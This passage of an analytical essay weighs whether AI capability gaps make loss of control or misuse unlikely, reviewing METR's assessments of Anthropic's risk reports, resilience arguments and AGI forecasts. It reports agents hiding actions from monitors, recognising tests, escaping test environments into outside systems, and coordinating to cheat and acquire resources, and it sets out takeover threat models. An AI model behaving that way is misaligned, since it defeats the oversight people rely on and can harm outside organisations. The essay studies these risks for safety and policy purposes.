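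| Concealment | Hiding its actions from monitors and its abilities from testers | Agents make errors they don't notice, which could give them away | Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use |
| Acquiring resources | Getting money, computing power and access | Luna's shop in San Francisco lost money | An agent that is good at hacking could steal them |

The gaps in planning and persistence are the best documented. There is much less evidence about concealment, and strong hacking skills could make up for weak business skills. Forgetfulness makes a months-long plot harder to sustain, but it also makes accidents more likely, since an agent can forget prohibitions as easily as goals.

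If a takeover needs all four abilities, lacking any one of them would prevent it, so the argument holds as long as at least one gap is real. If the chance of being wrong about each of two gaps is 20% and the errors are independent, the chance of being wrong about both is 4%. The actual chance is probably higher, because a better memory system would help with both planning and persistence.

In early 2026 METR assessed the risk of a rogue deployment, in which agents run without their developer's knowledge or permission, by the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. According to a summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the agents could plausibly start such a deployment but not robustly sustain one, which fits the table fairly well.

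### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August, Anthropic published its own assessment, covering February to July. The company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports this rating with eight claims. The first, that its models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", is an inability argument. Most of the others concern what the models are inclined to do and whether safeguards would limit the harm. For instance, Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about.

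On 20 October METR published its opinion of that case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training.

Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They describe their own review as "relatively lightweight", and they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review's publication, though it redacted nothing.

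METR's agreement therefore rests mostly on what the models can't do, which is likely to be the first part of the case to stop holding. Safeguards can stay in place as models improve, but the developer is working to remove the inabilities. Anthropic has since released stronger models, and METR's verdict on the July models may not hold for them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the separate danger of AI that automates AI research, METR likewise found that the risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

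Safeguards can also fail without being noticed. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous material. The gap affected the company's assessment of chemical and biological risks.

### One strong ability may be enough

Loss of control may need four abilities, but some kinds of misuse need only one from the AI, because a person supplies the rest. GPT-6 Astra fell well short of the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, but OpenAI said on 1 September that the model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports this statement and OpenAI's plan to limit the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first.

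Cryptography is an even clearer case. In July Anthropic announced that its researchers had used Claude Mythos Preview to find better attacks on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had discovered flaws in part of the internet's cryptography while testing its unreleased models.

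The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they were there from the start. The two companies don't consider them an immediate threat to the public, and the newer US standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, don't have them. Both companies are keeping their methods secret.

A criminal who had such a method wouldn't need the model to remember last week, run a shop or have good research judgement. Training also favours tasks that a computer can check, and hacking is often one of them, since a program can test whether an attack got in or a message was correctly decrypted. The abilities that improve fastest therefore include some of the most useful to an attacker.

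Biology gives some evidence on the other side. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of tasks that together model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading AI models of summer 2025, without the models' usual safety filters. The others had only the internet.

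Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching somebody do them.

The trial is good evidence that a model with a high score on a biology benchmark can't necessarily turn a beginner into a virologist, but weaker evidence that AI gave no help. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the data, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

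The trial also tested beginners with models that are now more than a year old. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst case, noting that experts can spot a model's errors and ask better questions. The contrast with hacking still makes sense, because an agent can carry out every step of a cyberattack itself but needs a person to do laboratory work. An inability argument is therefore stronger when the missing ability is physical.

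### A gap can close without a new model

Suppose a developer correctly finds that its model can't keep track of a project for more than a day. A better harness could later make that finding false without any change to the model. GPT-6 Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games, for example, jumped with a change of harness alone. A safety assessment therefore has to cover the best harness that anyone is likely to build while the model is in use. If the developer has released the weights, the model could be in use for years.

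Some gaps are easier to close in this way than others. Notes and searchable sessions already make up for much of an agent's poor memory, and a scheduled review can help an agent that never questions its plan, but nobody has found a comparable fix for poor judgement. Poor judgement is therefore a better reason than poor memory to think a system is safe. It still isn't very reassuring, because a system with bad judgement and a lot of access can do harm by accident.

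### Partners can supply what is missing

A group may have an ability that an AI system within it lacks, most obviously when the system is working with a person. Someone planning an attack can set the aim, choose the target and notice when the model has gone off course, so the model's weaknesses at these tasks offer little protection. An expert may be a more dangerous partner than a novice because the expert can make up for more of the model's weaknesses.

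Copies of a model can also divide up a job and check each other's work. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, cite an account of groups of agents that, over the summer, chose leaders and worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources, though nobody had assigned them to coordinate. Their recap is brief, and all three are committed pessimists about AI. Copies help less with a weakness they all share, so a thousand agents that can't judge a research idea individually are unlikely to judge it well together.

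Numbers can make up for unreliability, however, if failed attempts go unnoticed. Imagine that each attempt at an attack has a 1% chance of success and a 5% chance of alerting somebody who ends the whole campaign. Otherwise it fails without anyone noticing, and the attacker tries again. The chance that success comes first is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.05) ≈ 17%

If only one attempt in a thousand raises the alarm, the chance becomes 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.001), or about 91%. The agent is just as unreliable in both cases, so its failures protect people only when people detect them and act on them.

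### Tests can miss an ability

Failed attempts can't prove that a system will never succeed at a task. If a model fails 100 independent attempts at a dangerous task, its true success rate could still be as high as 3%, because a model with that rate would fail all 100 attempts about one time in 20 (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). Even a much lower rate could lead to some successes in deployment, where a popular model may get millions of attempts.

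The tests may also be too easy. METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, hoping to quickly set an upper limit on the model's abilities, but it didn't have enough hard tasks to do so. METR still believed that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, but that conclusion relied partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability also no longer distinguish between strong models.

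More troubling, a model may recognise a test and behave differently. AI Governance Tracker's summary lists this among the ways a dangerous ability could escape detection before release, and Anthropic acknowledges in its report that such awareness may be more common than it believes. Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risks of advanced AI, argues that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control. She adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the companies' alignment tests.

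So the inability argument still reasonably supports the conclusion that a single mid-2026 agent was unlikely to seize and keep control on its own. It applies much less to a skilled criminal using the same agent, or to next year's models.

### Do early failures teach people to prepare?

The gaps may make catastrophe less likely because incomplete systems make mistakes early, while the damage is still limited. This gives society a chance to prepare for more capable systems. There would be no such warning from a flawless system that suddenly turned dangerous.

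Events in 2026 partly support this view. During tests, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that recent breaches prompted some technology and government leaders to renew calls for curbs on AI. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). Cotra writes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. At the end of September, METR's president testified at a US Senate subcommittee hearing on "rogue AI" (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

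However, small failures can breed false confidence. Each time a company fixes a fault and nothing terrible happens, people may conclude that AI failures always end this way. Fixing visible faults also makes the record of failures a worse guide to the faults that remain. Suppose a system has 100 faults, half of which turn up in everyday use and half only in rare circumstances. Once engineers have fixed the 50 everyday faults, complaints will almost stop, although the other 50 remain.

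Failures also serve as warnings only if someone notices them. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases of its models gaining unauthorised access to outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a case from January, which the company identified only after finding more transcripts in August. OpenAI has said it could have reacted sooner to its own incident. If the companies that built the agents can miss a failure for months, other organisations can hardly count on learning from it in time.

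The incidents of 2026 seem to have made people more alert, but an open letter and a hearing don't yet amount to preparation. The firmest response so far followed deliberate research. After finding the cryptographic weaknesses, Anthropic and OpenAI moved up the replacement of their own vulnerable systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. They argue that looking for weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. Research can also provide a warning without an accident happening first, which matters for risks such as an engineered pandemic, where the first case could be catastrophic.

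### The case for resilience

If nobody can be sure which abilities a system lacks, or for how long, it makes sense to prepare for failures that can't be predicted exactly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want to make it central. By resilience they mean society's capacity to withstand harm, limit its spread and recover.

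They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, a well-aligned model from one company doesn't protect anyone from a different model, and attempts to keep capable models from people who would misuse them will sometimes fail. They therefore argue that society needs a broad set of defences, of which alignment is only one.

Kapoor and colleagues see institutions as a source of stability that also needs serious reform, and they have founded a research organisation, STABL, to study how to reform them. They disagree with two other camps. Many AI chief executives expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, and some of the industry's harshest critics expect the same and so concentrate on slowing AI down. Others treat existing institutions as fixed and try to shield them from AI. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide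 valuable time. Two of the three had earlier argued, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, that AI resembles electricity or the internet more than a separate species.

The new encryption standards show how resilience can work. Cryptographers developed them because they feared quantum computers, but the standards are also ready to replace the algorithms in which AI has now found weaknesses. They will help whether the attacker is a spy agency, a criminal or an AI agent acting on its own. Similarly, a hospital that can treat patients while its computers are down is protected whatever caused the outage.

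Resilience helps less where recovery may be impossible. Backups can restore a database, but they can't regain control from a system that has secured it permanently, and nothing can bring back people killed in a pandemic. Someone who thinks those outcomes are likely has good reason to put more effort into prevention, including slower development. Kapoor and colleagues' case for resilience is stronger when harm comes from many separate attacks and accidents, because limiting the damage from each one reduces the total.

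Resilience also takes time to build, and rushing to adopt AI can weaken it. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming integral to America's critical infrastructure faster than people can guard against the risks. If a water company lets an agent run its pumps and then dismisses the operators, it loses the people who know how to run the pumps by hand.

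## How should forecasts treat an AGI that arrives in parts?

A water company deciding whether to keep its operators trained needs to know when an agent could run the pumps without them. A forecast that AGI will arrive in 2030 doesn't give that date, because an agent might be able to run the pumps years before or after it can do most other jobs. The forecast date also depends heavily on the exact question forecasters were asked.

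### Two questions, two dates

Since 2020 Metaculus, a forecasting website, has collected public predictions on two AGI questions. For each, a single system has to pass every test on a list:

| | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with expert questioners, images and audio |
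| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on sentences with ambiguous pronouns; 75th percentile in SAT mathematics | At least 75% in every subject of a broad exam benchmark, and 90% on average |
| Other skills | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after under 100 hours of play | Solve 90% of a set of programming problems at the first attempt |
| Physical work | None | Assemble a model Ferrari from its instructions |
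| Median forecast | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |
| Middle half of the forecast | September 2026 to November 2029 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

The medians date from the second half of 2026, before METR's findings of that November, and are about three years and two months apart.

A question about SAT mathematics was still open even as AI was proving famous conjectures, partly because of the question's rules. They allow fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, and a model trained on much of the internet has almost certainly seen more. Part of the remaining wait may therefore be for a system that meets the rules, rather than for a more capable one. The stronger question has a different obstacle, since a language model that could do any desk job would still need a robot to build the car.

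The forecasts don't fit together well either. On a third question, the median gap between weak AGI and superintelligence is 28.1 months. Adding that gap to the September 2027 median for weak AGI puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for the first "general" AI. Adding medians from different groups of forecasters is a rough method, but the result suggests that they aren't picturing the same sequence of events.

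The dates are also unstable. In 2025 the median forecast for Metaculus' question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2027. It later moved to June 2028, then most of the way back.

### Every task or every occupation

Katja Grace and colleagues found a much larger gap when they surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The researchers' median forecasts were 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for machines being able to fully automate every occupation. These medians appear in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND that language models mostly drafted and people checked.

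Occupations are made up of tasks, so a machine that beats people at every task should be able to do every occupation. The date forecast for automating every occupation should therefore be no later than the date forecast for beating people at every task. Sarma and colleagues attribute the 69-year gap to the economic deployment that full automation also requires, but Grace and colleagues told respondents to both questions to think about feasibility, not adoption.

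A more likely explanation is that the two wordings made people think of different things. "Every task" may suggest a list of separate exercises, each of which a machine could learn. People who got the occupation question had to consider particular jobs first, such as surgeon and AI researcher, and then name one that would be among the last to be automated. That may have made them think about the hardest cases, and about the memory and judgement that a whole job requires.

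The survey is now mainly of historical interest. Its respondents knew GPT-4 but not the systems of 2026, and expert opinion was already changing fast. Their forecast date for AI doing all tasks was 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before, and their date for all occupations was 48 years earlier. In early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still described it as the most recent large-scale survey of experts. A newer survey by the AI Digest, whose 2025 results Epoch AI helped to analyse, covers a single year's progress, so its organisers can check the forecasts much sooner than anyone can check one for 2116.

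### The last missing ability or the first decisive one

Grace's questions and both Metaculus questions require everything on a list, so the slowest item determines the answer:

date of complete AGI = the latest of the dates on which its abilities arrive

A forecaster can also ask when AI will first have a single ability that could change the world on its own, in which case the forecast depends on whichever such ability arrives earliest.

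Suppose complete AGI requires five abilities, any one of which would make an AI world-changing, and each has an independent 50% chance of arriving by 2030. The chance that all five arrive is 0.5^5, or about 3%, while the chance that at least one does is about 97%. Someone with these beliefs could truthfully say that complete AGI is very unlikely by 2030 and that a world-changing AI is nearly certain. Real abilities tend to improve together, which would bring the two figures closer, but they would still differ.

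An employer who wants to replace a whole worker needs the later date, when AI has every required ability. That date depends heavily on which abilities are required, because adding one can only delay it. Someone preparing for danger needs the earlier date, when AI has a single dangerous ability, but has to argue that one ability is enough. The main candidate is AI research, because an AI that was good at it could help create the missing abilities.

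### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR doesn't accept payment for its work, according to Chan and Huamani's Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

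METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. As evidence, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4.

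METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also reported that AI couldn't yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that releasing it could help other developers move faster. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

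Anthropic's faster progress in late 2025 may instead have come from training models to reason at length. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's progress on the public index also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced models trained this way. Coding agents were too weak then to explain that speedup. Anthropic's speedup was similar in size, so the company may have got the same benefit from the same kind of training a year later.

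METR partly agrees, since it thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. A one-time improvement in training would make progress faster but steady, whereas AI that improves AI research should make progress keep accelerating. One year of noisy scores can't easily distinguish between these explanations, and METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted.

### How much faster are the researchers?

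If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) estimates the researchers' speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. If growth in compute hasn't sped up, algorithms have to improve roughly 2–3 times as fast as before.
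2. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are equally important, which gives

   speed-up in algorithms = √(speed-up in labour × speed-up in experiment compute)

If experiment compute does not speed up, labour has to speed up by 2² to 3², or 4–9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the figure today may be about 10.

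Cotra's result depends on the second step. If labour had only a third of the weight, the required speed-up would be 2³ to 3³, or 8–27 times.

Her estimate of 10 is close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff report informally. But such reports are weak evidence. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) warned that it is difficult to get well-calibrated answers to this kind of survey. Kwa (2026), also of METR, instead used the amount of code that Anthropic's staff added per day, which was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming the code was as good as before, Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had made researchers more than twice as productive, though some of his colleagues disagree.

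### From a speed-up to a date

The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which automated research leads to superintelligence within a few years. Five days after METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published the group's new forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by a substantial amount.

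They start from METR's figures. If AI accounts for 80% of a 90% acceleration, its own contribution is about 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 1.7 times the old pace. They then extend several trends:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Trend in "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
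| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Trend in how much faster staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |

These methods largely rely on Anthropic's data and its employees' opinions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If those sources are misleading, several of the dates will be wrong in the same direction.

The group's record also shows how far one piece of evidence can move a forecast. Less than three months earlier, under even its most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up this large by November had been less than 4%. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also expected a smaller speed-up, of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). In the spring, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028,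 according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The group has also overestimated the pace of progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure later revised to 75%.

Automating AI research and reaching superintelligence soon afterwards are also separate predictions. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes the loop that would connect them: better AI adds research labour, and the larger research effort produces better AI. He thinks METR's assessment is strong evidence that full automation is near, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. The pace of progress has already roughly doubled without faster growth in compute, which rules out the view that a shortage of compute makes extra labour nearly useless,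 though the shortage could still become serious later. Even without a runaway loop, Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster.

Cotra's simplest extrapolation has superintelligence arriving within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, though in late 2025 he thought human-level learning was 5–10 years away.

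### Where the extrapolation could fail

Kinniment and colleagues' time horizons, the lengths of task that models complete half the time, invite a similar calculation. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026,

months to reach a target = doubling time × log₂(target / 27 hours)

| Target, in working time | If horizons double every 3.6 months | If they double every 196 days, the trend since 2019 |
|---|---|---|
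| One month (167 hours) | September 2027 | April 2028 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | October 2028 | March 2030 |

An error in the starting point affects the forecast dates less than the choice of trend does. If the true horizon were 12 hours, less than half the starting value, the dates in the middle column would be only about four months later.

The larger problem is how to interpret the dates. The 27 hours apply only to checkable tasks, so the table forecasts when AI will complete half of the year-long checkable tasks, not when it will choose a good research project. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) looked for other methods partly because nobody knows what time horizon would correspond to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one would.

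If judgement lags behind, it could limit the benefit of everything else. Suppose that AI makes 80% of a researcher's work ten times faster, but choosing what to work on, the other 20%, still takes as long as before:

overall speed-up = 1 / (0.2 + 0.8 / 10) ≈ 3.6

Even if the 80% took no time at all, the researcher would be only five times faster. If researchers are ten times faster, as Cotra's figure suggests, then at most a tenth of their old work can still be done at human speed, so AI must already be helping with some of the judgement.

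The evidence on AI's research taste conflicts. In the median run of the AI Futures model that matches METR's speed-up, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher by September. But that result is inferred from the speed-up, and models showed poor judgement when Epoch AI tested them directly on research. Epoch tested public models on its own kind of work, so Anthropic's internal models could be better at Anthropic's work.

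Poor judgement may also matter less in AI research than in most jobs. Experiments often produce a score, so an agent with mediocre ideas can try many of them and keep the ones that work, if it has enough compute. The research could then produce better ways to train judgement, or a model that learns on the job. The gaps therefore don't rule out rapid progress in 2027, but they are good reason to doubt that researchers will become unnecessary as soon as the benchmark trends suggest.

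### Is AGI a milestone at all?

In *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that no capability threshold, including AGI, will have sudden effects. They contrast AGI with the first atomic bomb, which was a milestone because it was unmistakable and had immediate consequences. A technology changes the economy only as people adopt it, which requires new products, training, rules and ways of organising work. Factories, for example, took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign them around electric motors.

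People who expect automated research to come first reply that it avoids most of these adoption delays. An AI company can use a new model for research the day its training ends, without waiting for hospitals, regulators or customers. That research might then produce systems that are much easier for everyone else to adopt. Attackers also don't have to wait for society to adopt AI before they use it.

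Forecasters on Metaculus seem divided about the world's average economic growth five years after AGI. Their median forecast was 7.41% a year, more than twice the usual rate, but the lower end of their range was 3.38%, which would be normal. Only 35 people answered.

Kapoor and Narayanan have the better argument about most of the economy, which they expect to adopt AI slowly. A hospital won't reorganise its wards because a laboratory has announced a result. Their argument is weaker for AI research, where adoption is already fast. Even there, the change is unlikely to come on a single day. In its May review, METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially well before it was fully automated.

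Anthropic's safety policy uses a threshold that suits gradual change better than "AGI" does. Cotra explains that Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. On 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models.

### What a forecast should specify

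A useful forecast states the tasks, the success rate, the cost, how much people may help and which harness the system uses. For example:

*By 31 December 2028, an agent that any business can buy, in its developer's standard harness, will complete at least 90% of 300 freelance projects chosen at random from that month's listings. Independent professionals will judge the work at least as good as a human freelancer's. It will cost less than half the usual fee, and nobody will help the agent after giving it the brief.*

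Each condition excludes a result that could otherwise count as success. Random selection keeps a developer from choosing projects that suit its model. The success rate matters because an agent that finishes long jobs half the time may be dependable only on much shorter ones. Without a cost limit, a system could succeed by spending more than the work is worth. A skilled user could also supply the missing judgement if there were no rule about help. Naming the harness prevents disputes like the one over Astra's two scores on the same games.

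The forecaster should then give a probability and state the assumptions about the rest of the world behind it. The AI Futures dates, for instance, apply only if nobody deliberately slows development, so a pause would not prove them wrong. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts because such forecasts show a government what its choices might change.

Sarma and colleagues also suggest events that should make planners reconsider, such as agents independently completing multi-week software projects, or AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. These events are much better forecasting targets than "AGI", though the first still needs a specified success rate and the second needs a way to measure the share of research automated. The water company would need its own version, about pumps instead of freelance projects, with a success rate far above 90%.
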